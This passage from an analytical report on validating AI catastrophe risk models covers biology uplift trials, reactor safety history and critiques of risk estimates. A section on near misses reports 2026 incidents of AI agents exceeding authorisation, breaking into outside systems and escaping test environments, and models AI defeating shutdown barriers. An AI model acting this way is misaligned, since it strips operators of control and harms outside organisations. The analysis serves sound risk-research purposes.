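where V is the variance of predicted deaths across all the runs and V_i is the part that comes from input i alone. Three inputs accounted for about half of the variance in one scenario and about two-thirds in the other. They were the time between catching the virus and becoming infectious, the effect of social distancing on contacts, and the delay before people with the disease began to isolate.

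The program also magnified uncertainty. The standard deviation of the inputs was about 20% of their mean, but for predicted deaths it was 61% in one scenario and 39% in the other. In the second scenario, a single run with the standard settings reached 50,000 deaths after about 600 days, while other plausible inputs reached that number in under 200 days.

Even this wide spread of runs did not match what happened. Deaths in the UK rose earlier than the simulation predicted, probably because the epidemic had started earlier than the program assumed. The starting conditions and the basic rate of spread belonged to the scenario, which the testers held fixed, so varying the 19 inputs could not reveal an error there. The original *AI 2027* simulation had a similar gap, because it fixed the 10% by which each doubling shortened. (The Imperial team had not claimed to predict the death toll. Their main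 message was that the country would need several measures at once and that doing nothing would be disastrous, which did not depend on the exact numbers.)

Testing how uncertainty affects a model's recommendation can be more useful than testing how it affects the forecast. *Sensitivity Analysis and Optimization of Stochastic Epidemic Models under Parameter Uncertainty* (2026) reports that, in a simple epidemic model, the recommended policy includes more vaccination and more contact reduction when uncertainty in the inputs is taken into account than when the inputs are treated as known. This can happen if a faster epidemic than expected adds more harm than a slower one avoids. A modeller who uses a best guess for every input may therefore get the wrong policy even if none of the guesses is biased.

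The workshop also suggested checking the stability of Shapley values. An input's Shapley value is its average contribution to a change in the result, taken over every order in which the inputs could change. In the power plant model, suppose AI doubles the number of attempts from 50 to 100 and triples the chance of entry from 10% to 30%, while the chance of a shutdown after entry stays at 2%. Shutdowns rise from 0.1 to 0.6 a year, and the credit depends on which input changes first:

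| Order | Shutdowns due to extra attempts | Shutdowns due to easier entry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attempts change first | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Entry changes first | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Suppose a second expert thinks that AI will triple the attempts and double the chance of entry. The total is still 0.6, but the two Shapley values are swapped. A regulator who saw only the total would think the experts agreed, even though one would spend the security budget on deterring attackers and the other on locking them out.

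Jackson and colleagues suggest that if the order of importance stays the same across different experts' inputs, the model is at least internally coherent. This is a modest achievement, because experts who have read the same reports tend to produce the same order, and changing the inputs cannot reveal that the equation lacks a term for defenders who adapt.

### When several models agree

Comparing models with different equations can reveal some of these structural errors. Jackson and colleagues prefer several models to one, partly because different questions need different models. They also argue that agreement between models built on different assumptions should increase confidence, and that disagreement shows which assumptions matter most.

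The more two models have in common, the less their agreement should raise confidence in their answer. Suppose each model has a 70% chance of picking the better of two safeguards, and both pick the same one. If their errors are independent, the chance that they are right is 84%. If the second model is a copy of the first, the chance is still 70%. If there is a 50% chance that they share a crucial assumption that forces them to give the same answer, and their errors are otherwise independent, the chance that they are right is 75%. The AI Futures Project's three forecasting methods use the same projections of computing power, so they lie somewhere between copies and independent models.

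Weather forecasters can combine several models by giving more weight to those that have predicted well, a technique called Bayesian model averaging. This works because they can check their forecasts against new weather every day. AI risk modellers have no catastrophes to check their models against, so any average they produce depends on someone's judgement about which models to include and how much to trust each.

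Models can also rank the same measure as best even when they give very different estimates of the total risk. Jackson and colleagues think this kind of agreement may matter more for decisions than accurate totals do. In the power plant example, suppose AI has raised the chance of entry to 50%. The owner can buy stronger passwords, which cut entries by 80%, or manual backup controls, which halve the chance that an intruder shuts the plant down.

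| Model | Shutdowns a year with neither measure | With stronger passwords | With manual controls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leaky network | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| Fragile plant | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| Fragile plant where most blocked attackers find another way in | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.25 |

The first two models differ by a factor of five on the total, but both favour passwords. They must agree on this because each measure multiplies the risk by a fixed fraction, so the disputed baseline cancels out of the comparison. For the same reason, a ranking can stay the same despite large errors in a baseline such as the number of ransomware gangs.

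In the third model, attackers who fail with a password usually get in through an unpatched server, so the passwords prevent only 20% of entries and the ranking reverses. Ten more models that left out this switch would all have favoured passwords. Agreement between models is therefore good evidence that the baseline doesn't affect the ranking, but poor evidence about the effect of any response that they all leave out.

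Agreement also cannot reveal a missing scenario. Many participants at the workshop regarded current estimates as lower bounds on the total risk, because modellers can cover only a small part of what might go wrong. This holds only if the estimates for the covered scenarios are not too high. If a model estimates the damage from one kind of attack at $100 million a year and the real figure is $10 million, the estimate may exceed the combined damage from that attack and all the missing ones.

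### Novices in a laboratory

Partial validation means testing one component or assumption of a model against data when the whole cannot be tested. Jackson and colleagues propose using randomised trials of uplift and comparing each result with the model's estimate before adding the result to the model. The comparison must come first because once modellers have adjusted the model to fit the trial, its agreement with the trial is no longer a test.

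Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest such trial in biology, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and split them at random into two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading language models of summer 2025 with their safety filters turned off. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The core tasks were keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. The people who judged the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

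Five of the 76 people with only the internet (6.6%) completed all the core tasks, compared with four of the 77 who also had AI (5.2%). AI looked more helpful on some individual tasks. In cell culture, for example, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the other group, though the difference was just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The AI group also got at least as far on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

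The trial had only nine successes in total, so its main result is compatible with very different effects. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group would succeed. Their later calculations imply that a trial of this size would have had only a 36% chance of detecting an improvement if AI had raised completion from 6.6% to about 12%, and a 73% chance if AI had raised it to about 17%.

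In a Bayesian calculation that assumes no prior knowledge of how often novices succeed, the main result, based on nine successes, favours "no effect" over "AI doubles success" by about 4 to 1, and over "AI multiplies success by five" by about 120 to 1. A risk model that assumed a fivefold uplift for novices in mid-2025 therefore fails the test badly, while one that assumed a doubling becomes only somewhat less credible.

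Hong and colleagues got a more precise estimate by pooling all five tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing the results. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. For completing the whole core sequence, the estimate is 1.32. A modeller who treated the three core tasks as independent steps and cubed 1.42 would get 2.9, more than double the direct estimate. The trial can therefore test a model's assumption that steps are independent, as well as its figure for AI's effect on each step.

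The trial also tested the experts who supply such numbers. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists to predict the results. The median forecasts were that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would succeed. Both were too high, the second by a factor of five. However, they imply that AI multiplies the success rate by 2.25, which is just inside the trial's range for the core sequence. A model built on these forecasts would have clearly overestimated how many novices succeed, but the trial would not have ruled out its estimate of how much AI helps them.

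### From the laboratory to the risk model

A trial of novices tests only some of the steps needed to cause a catastrophe. Hong's team supplied the laboratory and the materials, simplified some tasks, and did not ask anyone to combine the steps into a complete project. The participants had no reason to do harm and could use the equipment only during fixed sessions. The trial also did not directly measure how much AI helps trained scientists, who may be the more dangerous group.

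Parry and colleagues asked the forecasters how much the result should matter for the real danger, defined as a human-caused outbreak in 2028, accidental or deliberate, that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. After learning that AI had not helped much, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of its probability from 0.3% to 0.2%. They then considered a repeat of the trial with newer AI. Their estimate would be 0.7% if 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group succeeded, and 1.3% if half of the AI group succeeded.

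In the forecasters' view, five times as much success in the laboratory would roughly double the risk, and ten times as much would roughly quadruple it. We would expect this pattern if people like the trial's novices accounted for about a third of the risk and the rest came from sources that AI help for novices does not affect. A model that multiplied the total risk by the measured uplift would show it rising much faster. However, the forecasters' view is a judgement that no trial has tested.

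The trial's estimate of uplift is already out of date. Four new frontier models appeared while the trial was running, according to one of the researchers (METR, 2026). Medical research has the same problem. Randomised trials are the better method, but *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) reports that the median trial tested a language model released 21 months earlier, compared with 3 months for the median preprint.

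*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) gives a reason to expect newer models to help novices more. It reviews the participants' conversations with AI and finds that the 2025 models often gave them wrong advice, for instance about which pieces of DNA to use. It also shows a 2026 model giving the right advice. So the novices' lack of practical skill was not the only barrier, and newer models may have removed part of what held them back. But novices may still fail to carry out correct instructions, and participants in both groups of the original trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model.

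The trial's figure of 1.42 applies to mid-2025 systems, and Hong and colleagues warn against using it as a worst-case estimate for the most advanced AI. The result for the internet group should stay useful for longer, since it measures what novices can do without AI. Five of the group's 76 members succeeded, so the true rate probably lies between 3% and 14%. That range is wide but much better than the earlier guesses, such as the virologists' median of 30%. Such baselines may become harder to measure. Jackson and colleagues expect that as AI becomes part of ordinary work, researchers will struggle to find data on attacks without it, and may have to recruit people and withhold it from them.

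In 2025, language models were beating experts on written biology tests, yet novices who used them did not complete the core laboratory tasks more often than novices without them. A risk model that assumes test scores translate directly into real-world success would have predicted this result wrongly, and its builders would need to explain why it should work for 2026 systems.

The METR author proposes running trials like this about every six months to check whether the quicker tests that developers run on each new model are still a good guide. The trial cost $1.9 million, but he considers skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money, since it took four people more than a year. He also notes that the trial may have understated what AI can do, partly because 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work for advice.

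Smaller and faster studies can be hard to interpret. The AI developer Reflection compared its new model with a competitor's, Kimi K3, by having novices use them to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) acknowledges that the study was small, had no laboratory work and contained a significant outlier, but concludes that neither model gives novices material help. A small sample with an outlier would normally leave that question open. Comparing two models also tests whether releasing one of them adds to the danger, and would show no difference if both helped a great deal.

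### What near misses can and cannot test

Experiments on loss of control are harder to design because a real test of whether people can stop a powerful AI system would be dangerous. The main alternative is to study near misses. In 2026, developers disclosed several incidents in which AI agents went beyond what their operators had authorised, in some cases by breaking into the computer systems of outside organisations.

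Since the late 1970s, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has analysed near misses at reactors by estimating how likely a core melt was, given what had already failed. The bowtie model of loss of control described earlier allows the same calculation. Its path for AI that defeats shutdown mechanisms has three barriers, with failure probabilities of 65%, 60% and 40%. If an incident got past the first barrier, the chance that the other two would also have failed is 60% × 40%, or 24%.

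It would be absurd to conclude that the 2026 incidents came within a 24% chance of catastrophe. The last two figures describe safeguards against much more capable future systems, and the incident would provide no evidence for either of them. A near miss can replace a guess with an observation only for the barriers that it actually tested. Loss-of-control models make several assumptions, and the incidents bear on some far more than others:

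| Assumption | What the 2026 incidents add |
| --- | --- |
| AI agents will take harmful steps that nobody authorised | Strong evidence that this can happen outside thought experiments |
| Isolated test environments will contain them | Clear evidence of failure, but no failure rate |
| Safeguards fail independently of each other | Useful evidence if investigators report every safeguard that an agent got past |
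| People will notice and stop an agent that misbehaves | Some reassurance about current systems, although people sometimes noticed only afterwards |
| AI systems will pursue lasting goals of their own | Little evidence, since an agent may break rules simply to finish the task it has |
| An AI system could prevent people from regaining control | Almost none, because no agent was capable enough to test it |

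The incidents mainly support Carlsmith's claim that some AI systems will seek access or resources in ways their designers did not intend. His fourth premise also requires more than $1 trillion of damage, far more than the incidents caused. The incidents somewhat weaken Thorstad's complaint that theorems about power-seeking don't show how trained systems behave, but not his main objection that avoiding a shutdown is very different from disempowering humanity.

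Estimating a failure rate requires knowing how many tests were run, not just how many failed. Five known escapes from test environments would mean a rate of 0.5% if developers ran 1,000 comparable tests, but 0.0005% if they ran a million. The escapes happened under particular conditions, sometimes because someone had set up a test wrongly, so the rate could be different in ordinary use. The count also leaves out escapes that nobody noticed, which matter most for a model of deceptive AI.

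Selective reporting adds to the problem. The workshop's participants worried that developers publicise successes and keep quiet about failures, and that a company that discloses a danger before fixing it could face lawsuits. Jackson and colleagues suggest legal protection for those who report in good faith, and an independent body to collect the reports. They cite the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs because airlines were reluctant to share such information directly with their regulator. Such a system would give modellers data on many more minor incidents, but a sudden rise in reports could mean either more failures or a greater willingness to report them.

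### Keeping track of assumptions

Both the laboratory trial and the incidents overtook assumptions that modellers could reasonably have made a year earlier. Jackson and colleagues consider it more tractable to keep a model's assumptions up to date than to validate the whole model. They want modellers to record the evidence for each assumption and their confidence in it, so that someone can see which ones a new event has undermined. A few entries might look like this:

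| Assumption | Evidence when the modeller wrote it down | Event that should prompt a review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI makes novices about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a laboratory task | Trial with mid-2025 models | A newer model gives correct advice where those models failed |
| Test environments contain AI agents | No known escapes | The first documented escape |
| Companies' defences stay the same for a year | Modeller's judgement | Many companies start using AI to find and repair security flaws |

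The first two of these events have now happened. Workshop participants did not agree on how often modellers should update their models, but most wanted substantive new evidence to trigger a review, rather than the calendar alone. An annual review could leave a model wrong for months after an important release and then waste effort in a year when little had changed. Modellers would need access to incident reports, intelligence about criminals and records of how people use AI systems, much of which belongs to AI companies.

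Such a list includes only the assumptions somebody thought to write down. The ransomware modellers knew they had left out defenders' responses and said so. An assumption that seems too obvious to mention, such as that the attackers are human, would not be listed, so no event would prompt anyone to review it.

### Half a century of reactor predictions

The nuclear industry has operated long enough to show how a catastrophe model performed. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 examined two American power plants in detail and estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. According to its executive summary for the public, with 100 reactors running, an accident that killed 1,000 people was about as likely as a meteorite strike that killed the same number.

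The Commission later asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. In 1978 the group praised the method and called for its wider use. It could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but it was confident that the study had greatly understated their uncertainty. The reasons included limited data and the difficulty of accounting for a single cause that disables several safeguards at once. The group also found that the executive summary described the study poorly. In January 1979 the Commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it did not consider the overall risk estimate reliable. About ten weeks later, a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

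Two more core-melt accidents at power stations followed, at Chernobyl in 1986 and at Fukushima in 2011. Here is how the record compares with the 1975 estimate, using rounded figures for years of operation:

| Reactors | Years of operation | Accidents expected | Accidents that happened | Chance of at least that many |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States, up to Three Mile Island | 500 | 0.025 | 1 | 2.5% |
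| United States, up to now | 5,000 | 0.25 | 1 | 22% |
| World, up to now | 20,000 | 1 | 3 | 8% |

The answer depends on which years, reactors and accidents one counts. The first row ends just after an accident, which exaggerates the rate. The second row includes decades in which American plants were safer because of what operators and regulators learned in 1979, so those years are a poor test of the 1975 figure. The third includes the Soviet design used at Chernobyl, which the study never examined. It also counts Fukushima as one accident, although three reactors melted down there after the same tsunami. Counting reactors instead would give five, and including fuel damage in small early reactors would give more.

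On the worldwide figures, the estimate was too low by a factor of about three to five, a serious error that could lead a regulator to accept an unacceptable risk. Yet even after fifty years, the record is still consistent with the estimate being right for the plants it described. There is no guarantee of even this much evidence for testing a model of AI catastrophe, because the systems it describes would be obsolete within a few years and the first accident might be so severe that there would be no later ones to learn from.

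The study's ranking of accident paths did better. Regulators had concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe, but the study found that small leaks, routine disturbances and human error contributed more to the risk. At Three Mile Island, a routine disturbance opened a valve that then failed to close, and water escaped as it would through a small leak. Operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. The study also ranked a long loss of electrical power among the leading paths, and such a loss caused the cores at Fukushima to melt.

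The ranking was right about the kinds of accident but not about their details. Fault trees at the time mostly covered operators who failed to act, whereas the operators at Three Mile Island took a wrong action because they thought it was right. At Fukushima, the tsunami knocked out backup power for several reactors at once, a common-cause failure of the sort that had worried Lewis's group. A generous reader could also match just three accidents to many different rankings. Even so, identifying the small leak in advance, against the prevailing view, was an impressive success for the study.

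Touzet and colleagues attribute part of the improvement in nuclear and aviation safety to risk modelling. The reactor study suggests that a model can contribute by showing where to look for risks, even if its estimate of the total risk is unreliable. But the study's authors could examine the pumps, valves and wiring of two real plants, and much of their ranking came from how those parts depended on each other. AI developers have no comparable plan of how a system's parts produce its behaviour. A ranking of the steps in a cyberattack can draw on some knowledge of this kind, because analysts know how company networks work, while a ranking of the ways people might lose control of AI has very little to draw on.

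A correct ranking also has to reach the people who can act on it. The study had identified small leaks as a leading danger more than three years before Three Mile Island, but the operators' training still focused on large ones.

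## Do these models lend authority to their authors' assumptions?

The Reactor Safety Study's public summary made reassuring numbers look more reliable than they were. Critics say AI risk models do the same for alarming numbers. In the strongest version of their argument, a researcher who already believes AI is dangerous chooses a model structure, fills it with numbers that seem reasonable to someone with that belief, and gets an alarming answer. The researcher then publishes the answer with equations, code and an uncertainty interval, and a minister who would have ignored the opinion alone takes the calculation seriously.

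The criticism that these models lend authority to their authors' assumptions combines three claims that need separate evidence: that the output only restates the inputs, that the formal presentation hides this, and that readers defer to the result.

### Restated assumptions and slippery words

All valid calculations draw their conclusions from their assumptions, so doing this is not a fault in a model. A better test is whether the modellers could have written down the answer before they built the model. The bowtie model of loss of control does badly on this test because some of its inputs came from surveys about the same risk it estimates. The race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman does well because they needed a calculation to find that teams cut more corners when they can see their rivals' progress.

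Growiec and Prettner's advice to accept almost no risk comes mostly from the very high value of a year of life in their equations. Their result therefore largely restates an assumption, but a reader has to work through the equations to identify it.

The economist Paul Romer coined the term "mathiness" for a style that mixes words and symbols, as real mathematical theory does, but leaves room for slippage between them and makes it hard to tell theoretical statements from empirical ones. *Mathiness in the Theory of Economic Growth* (Romer, 2015) criticises papers on economic growth by Lucas and Moll and by McGrattan and Prescott. Uneasy Money's *Romer v. Lucas* (2015) summarises the accusation: these economists used models as cover for assumptions that guaranteed the results they wanted.

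Romer contrasts this with Robert Solow's theory of growth, in which the word "capital" corresponds to a variable in the equations and to figures in the national accounts. He does not want economists to use less mathematics. In a post introducing the paper, he writes that careful theory brings clarity and precision, and that mathiness could provoke a backlash against it. He also fears that if readers can't tell mathiness from careful theory, mathiness will displace it because it takes less work to produce.

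His complaint suggests checking whether the main word means the same thing in the conclusion as in the equation. Turner and colleagues pass this check because they define "power" precisely and don't claim to have proved anything about real superintelligent AI. A briefing that cited their theorems as proof that AI will try to take over would fail it, because the meaning of "power" would have changed.

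### Pindyck and the climate models

Robert Pindyck, an economist at MIT, made all three claims against integrated assessment models, which link greenhouse gas emissions to warming and warming to economic losses. The US government used three of these models to estimate the social cost of carbon, the damage from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. Pindyck (2015) argues in *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy* that the models give policy "a veneer of scientific legitimacy".

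One of his targets is the formula for damage. In a widely used model called DICE, warming of T degrees leaves a share L of economic output, where

L = 1/(1 + aT + bT²)

and a and b are constants. Pindyck objects that no theory or data support this formula, and that T³ would be just as defensible as T². To see how much this matters, set a to zero and choose b so that two degrees of warming costs 2% of output. At six degrees, the formula with T² gives a loss of 16% and the one with T³ gives 36%. A Monte Carlo simulation that drew b at random would not reveal the gap.

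The discount rate matters even more. At 5% a year, $100 of damage in 50 years counts as about $9 today, and at 1% about $61. Pindyck reports that William Nordhaus put the social cost of carbon at $11 a ton, while Nicholas Stern's recommendations implied more than $200, mainly because Stern used a lower rate. Pindyck thinks the model is almost a distraction once someone has chosen the rate.

Pindyck relies on history for the claim about readers. Simulations in the early 1970s supported the "Limits to Growth" argument that the world would soon run out of resources and its economies would shrink. The simulations left out that rising prices lead people to use less of a scarce resource and find substitutes. Pindyck believes people trusted the argument partly because solving the models took a computer. This is plausible, but he offers no evidence on what people would have believed without the simulations.

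He also acknowledges that defenders of the models say every model simplifies, a flawed model is better than none, and experts have models in their heads anyway, so it is better to write them down. He proposes writing down something much simpler. Experts might give a 20% chance that climate change cuts output by 10% in 50 years, a 10% chance of a 30% cut and a 5% chance of a 50% cut. The expected loss is then 7.5% of output. Dividing its present value by the emissions cuts needed to prevent it gives a rough cost per ton.

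This calculation still requires a discount rate, and its result is seven times as large at 1% as at 5%. Pindyck accepts this and suggests trying a range of rates. His alternative therefore keeps the assumption that caused most of the problems but makes it explicit. His argument is strong against elaborate models with hidden guesses, but it gives little reason to avoid using numbers altogether.

Pindyck's objections to the damage formula mainly concern highly aggregated climate models. Weyant (2017), in *Some Contributions of Integrated Assessment Models of Global Climate Change*, distinguishes these from models that describe climate impacts and ways to cut emissions in some detail, without necessarily adding up all the damage. AI risk models differ in a similar way. For example, an estimate of which step in a ransomware attack AI makes easier does not depend on a formula for the total harm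 to civilisation.

Critiques of models can also lend authority to a political position. The Institute for Energy Research, an advocacy group, quoted Pindyck's remark about the veneer when it attacked the simulations as flimsy and arbitrary. According to a reply in Resources to an earlier version of his argument, his criticisms were important, but opponents of climate policy had misinterpreted his conclusions. A model's weakness does not show that the danger is small, and Pindyck himself thinks the possibility of a catastrophe should be the main reason for strict limits on emissions.

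### Three ways to justify a probability

The best-known criticism of AI risk estimates comes from the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) argues that a forecaster has only three ways to persuade a sceptic, and that all of them fail for extinction caused by AI.

An inductive estimate relies on past cases, as when an insurer predicts a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. Choosing a different set of drivers might change the insurer's answer by 20%. For AI, people have suggested using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as the past cases. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

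A deductive estimate relies on a trusted theory. Scientists can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can model how frequency falls with size. They can also calculate how big an impact would cause a global catastrophe. No comparable theory covers technological progress and government. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power human-level AI needs by comparing it with the brain, but Narayanan and Kapoor consider the assumptions behind these estimates much shakier than those used for asteroids. The estimates also don't address loss of control.

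That leaves subjective estimates, which Narayanan and Kapoor describe as "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 0.25% or less, and another quarter put it at 12% or more. Their written reasons rarely involved a quantitative model, especially of what would happen after someone built powerful AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a good record makes up for a forecaster's lack of a method. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who is equally good but never gives a probability below 1%. If the two forecast different events of all kinds, each would need to make about a hundred million forecasts before the first was 95% likely to have the better score under a common scoring rule.

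That figure overstates the difficulty. About 100,000 questions would be enough if both forecasters answered the same ones, and about 1,000 would be enough if every question concerned an event with a true chance below 1%. People can therefore detect a habit of exaggerating rare events. The real obstacle is that nobody has 1,000 resolved questions about events comparable to extinction by AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government must give reasons when it restricts people, and that it should not limit freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their example is a restriction on open release of AI models, which would disadvantage the people and companies who benefit from them. They do not object to forecasting extinction as an academic exercise, or to private companies using the results.

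For the same reason, they place the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, and examine only reasons why estimates might be too high, such as that people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. This is a reasonable rule for deciding who has to make their case first, but it gives a one-sided picture of the probability. The essay also claims that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, but leaves the defense of that claim for a later essay. One reader objected that uncertainty applies in both directions and that this claim needs support too.

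Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strong against an extinction probability that rests only on judgement, including one calculated by multiplying six judgements together. It is weaker against models that start from data, such as the ransomware model, which uses crime statistics. They also support forecasting nearer milestones, such as AI's effect on the labour market, because forecasters can build a relevant track record on these.

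### Do readers defer to mathematics?

Eriksson (2012), in *The nonsense math effect*, tested whether mathematics impresses people. In the experiment, 200 people with postgraduate degrees read the abstracts of two published papers and rated the quality of the research from 0 to 100. One paper was about food sharing among foragers and the other about the job prospects of people with criminal records. Eriksson added a sentence with an equation to one of the abstracts, chosen at random. The sentence came from an unrelated paper on reaction times and made no sense there.

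| Field of degree | Participants | Average extra points for the abstract with the equation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Humanities and social science | 84 | 6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Mathematics, science and technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Everyone | 200 | 4.7 |

The average effect was modest. The difference between each participant's two ratings had a standard deviation of 21 points, more than four times the average advantage. Experience didn't seem to weaken the effect, which was at least as strong among those who had read more than 100 research reports as among those who had read 10 to 100. Participants with degrees in mathematics, science or technology were not impressed, but Eriksson notes that something other than their mathematical training could explain this.

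The conditions in this experiment were very different from those in a government department. The participants earned 50 cents for about five minutes' work and had no colleagues to consult, whereas a ministry can ask its own analysts to check a model. However, the equations in AI risk models do make sense, and the doubt is about whether they describe the world. A mathematician can spot a meaningless equation immediately but may be no better than anyone else at judging how fast AI will improve.

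*AI 2027* shows how widely a forecast can spread. Within a few weeks of publication, almost a million people had visited the website and 166,000 had watched one interview, according to a message from its team that titotal quotes. Team members had given talks at Harvard, OpenAI and the Federation of American Scientists. A video about the scenario later drew millions of views. titotal suspects that the forecast spread because it combined a gripping story with research that looked rigorous, and reports having seen people base life decisions on it.

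These figures measure attention, but not whether readers deferred to the forecast. Many visitors may have come for the story and never opened the forecast, and others may have read it and disagreed. An experiment like Eriksson's could separate the story's influence from that of the graphs and technical appendices. One group would read the story alone, another would read it with the graphs and appendices, and both would then estimate when AI will outperform human programmers. If the second group's estimates were closer to the scenario's dates, researchers could add an error to the appendices and see whether readers noticed.

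Officials can also misread a number without deferring to it. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of Lina Khan, who called herself an optimist about technology when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission because she put the probability of doom at only 15%. This bewildered experts, since most people would find a 15% chance of catastrophe terrifying. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that experts turn vague fears into precise-looking numbers, and policymakers then turn the numbers back into vague fears. If so, Khan's listeners learned very little from her number, but they weren't overawed by it either.

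### The case for writing the numbers down

Touzet and colleagues give several reasons to quantify AI risk. Numbers make it easier to rank scenarios and to weigh a technology's risks against its benefits. A model that splits a scenario into steps can show where AI adds most to the danger, and so where a safeguard would help most. Analysts can check individual estimates against experiments or incident records and correct them. They can also attach a confidence level to each number, which is hard to do with a phrase such as "serious risk".

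However, they concede part of the charge and warn of quantitative bias, the tendency to give too much weight to numbers, especially precise ones. They do not claim that quantitative estimates are more accurate than qualitative ones, only that they are more useful to someone who remembers where the numbers came from.

Corrections are the best evidence that formal models open their assumptions to scrutiny. titotal could find the error in *AI 2027*'s research speed-up because the team published its code. Growiec and Prettner published their equations, so anyone can work out how much they assume a year of life is worth. Nobody could have found a comparable mistake in a sentence saying that AI might soon outperform programmers. Formal presentation therefore makes assumptions easier to find for readers who work through the code or equations, although it hides them from casual readers.

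The determined readers may find errors too late, though. titotal's critique appeared about two months after the scenario, when the website had already had more than half a million visitors. Some of those visitors will never have heard about the correction. A modeller can pay for a review before publication, when an error is still easy to fix.

Explicit models also help people find out what they disagree about. Lifland and Jurkovic's inputs show that the two differed mainly over how capable a superhuman coder must be. If each had published only a date, a reader might have thought they disagreed about the pace of AI progress.

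Lifland and his co-authors accept that their forecast relies heavily on judgement, but argue that modelling plus intuition is better than intuition alone. Lifland gives the example of someone deciding whether to go to law school, which costs a lot at the start and pays off over a career. Someone who enrols while refusing to guess when AI will transform legal work is acting as if the change is far off or unlikely. Lifland considers his recent models much better than his earlier estimates, which were closer to pure intuition, but testing his assessment would require a record of resolved forecasts made with and without models.

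### What the equations add to a hand-drawn curve

The blogger dynomight, in *Scribble-based forecasting and AI 2027*, is less sure that the modelling contributes much. One way to forecast is to think hard and make up some numbers, and the formal way adds a made-up model to put the numbers into. In dynomight's view, people find the formal version harder to argue with only because the mathematics makes it harder to see what the made-up numbers mean.

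dynomight thinks simulation works best when a system follows well-understood rules whose consequences are too complicated to work out by hand. The physics of climate is like this, because computers can track how clouds, ocean currents and ice affect each other. The number of countries with nuclear weapons is not, since nobody knows the rules well enough. A forecaster might do better by noting that nine countries acquired them in 80 years and guessing that there will be about 18 after another 80. The same distinction helps explain Pindyck's complaint, which is mostly about the economic half of the climate models, where the rules are unknown.

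By this standard, *AI 2027*'s time-horizon method gains little from being formal, since it mainly extends one upward trend, and dynomight even thinks the equations make the forecast look weaker than it is. Critics can attack the mathematics, but AI systems' time horizons may keep growing anyway. Formality may therefore have slightly reduced the authors' authority.

To show the alternative, dynomight drew 50 plausible curves by hand on a graph of METR's measurements and counted when they reached each threshold:

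| Time horizon at 80% success | Published median date | Curves that get there by 2050 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 month | 2032 | 94% |
| 1 year | 2034 | 88% |
| 10 years | 2037 | 54% |

The forecast uses no equations, and the drawings make it obvious that it is a judgement, but a casual reader could still misread the table. Only 54% of the 50 curves reach ten years by 2050, so the median date for all of them must be close to 2050. The published date of 2037 makes sense only as the median of the curves that reach ten years by 2050, which the table doesn't explain.

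dynomight's account leaves out one place where *AI 2027*'s equations did real work. Few people could draw the effect of the research speed-up accurately by hand. That part of the model also contained the most consequential error. Equations therefore seem most valuable for interactions that intuition handles badly, and those are also the parts that most need an independent check.

### Reassuring numbers and missing ones

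The same criticism applies to optimistic models, as the Reactor Safety Study shows. Froolow's low estimate of AI risk depended on using the wrong kind of average. Nordhaus's figure of $11 a ton depended on a high discount rate as much as Stern's $200 depended on a low one.

One of titotal's six curves levels off before AI becomes a superhuman coder. titotal chose the level arbitrarily, said so, and endorsed none of the curves. Without that disclosure, an official who opposed AI regulation could have presented the curve as a model showing that progress will soon stop.

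People who refuse to model still make assumptions. Lifland points out that "extreme uncertainty" about when AI will match humans can mean very different things. Someone who considers each of the next 1,000 years equally likely gives it a 1% chance of happening within ten years, while someone who gives even a little weight to the forecasts of AI companies' staff will put the chance much higher. Both could honestly say they don't know when it will happen, but they would prepare for very different futures.

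One way to test whether a model adds anything to its author's beliefs is to run it with the numbers of someone who disagrees. Cappelen and colleagues did this by putting an imaginary optimist's numbers and an imaginary pessimist's into the same formula. Nobody who sees both results could think that the formula supports either one, but a reader who sees only one result, based on one modeller's beliefs, could make that mistake.

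## Which policy decisions an unvalidated model can support

Nobody has validated a model of AI catastrophe for estimating the total risk, but many decisions don't depend on the total. A model needs the least validation to help decide what to study, more to rank safeguards, still more to set a legal limit on risk, and the most to justify a costly or irreversible measure.

### Deciding what to measure

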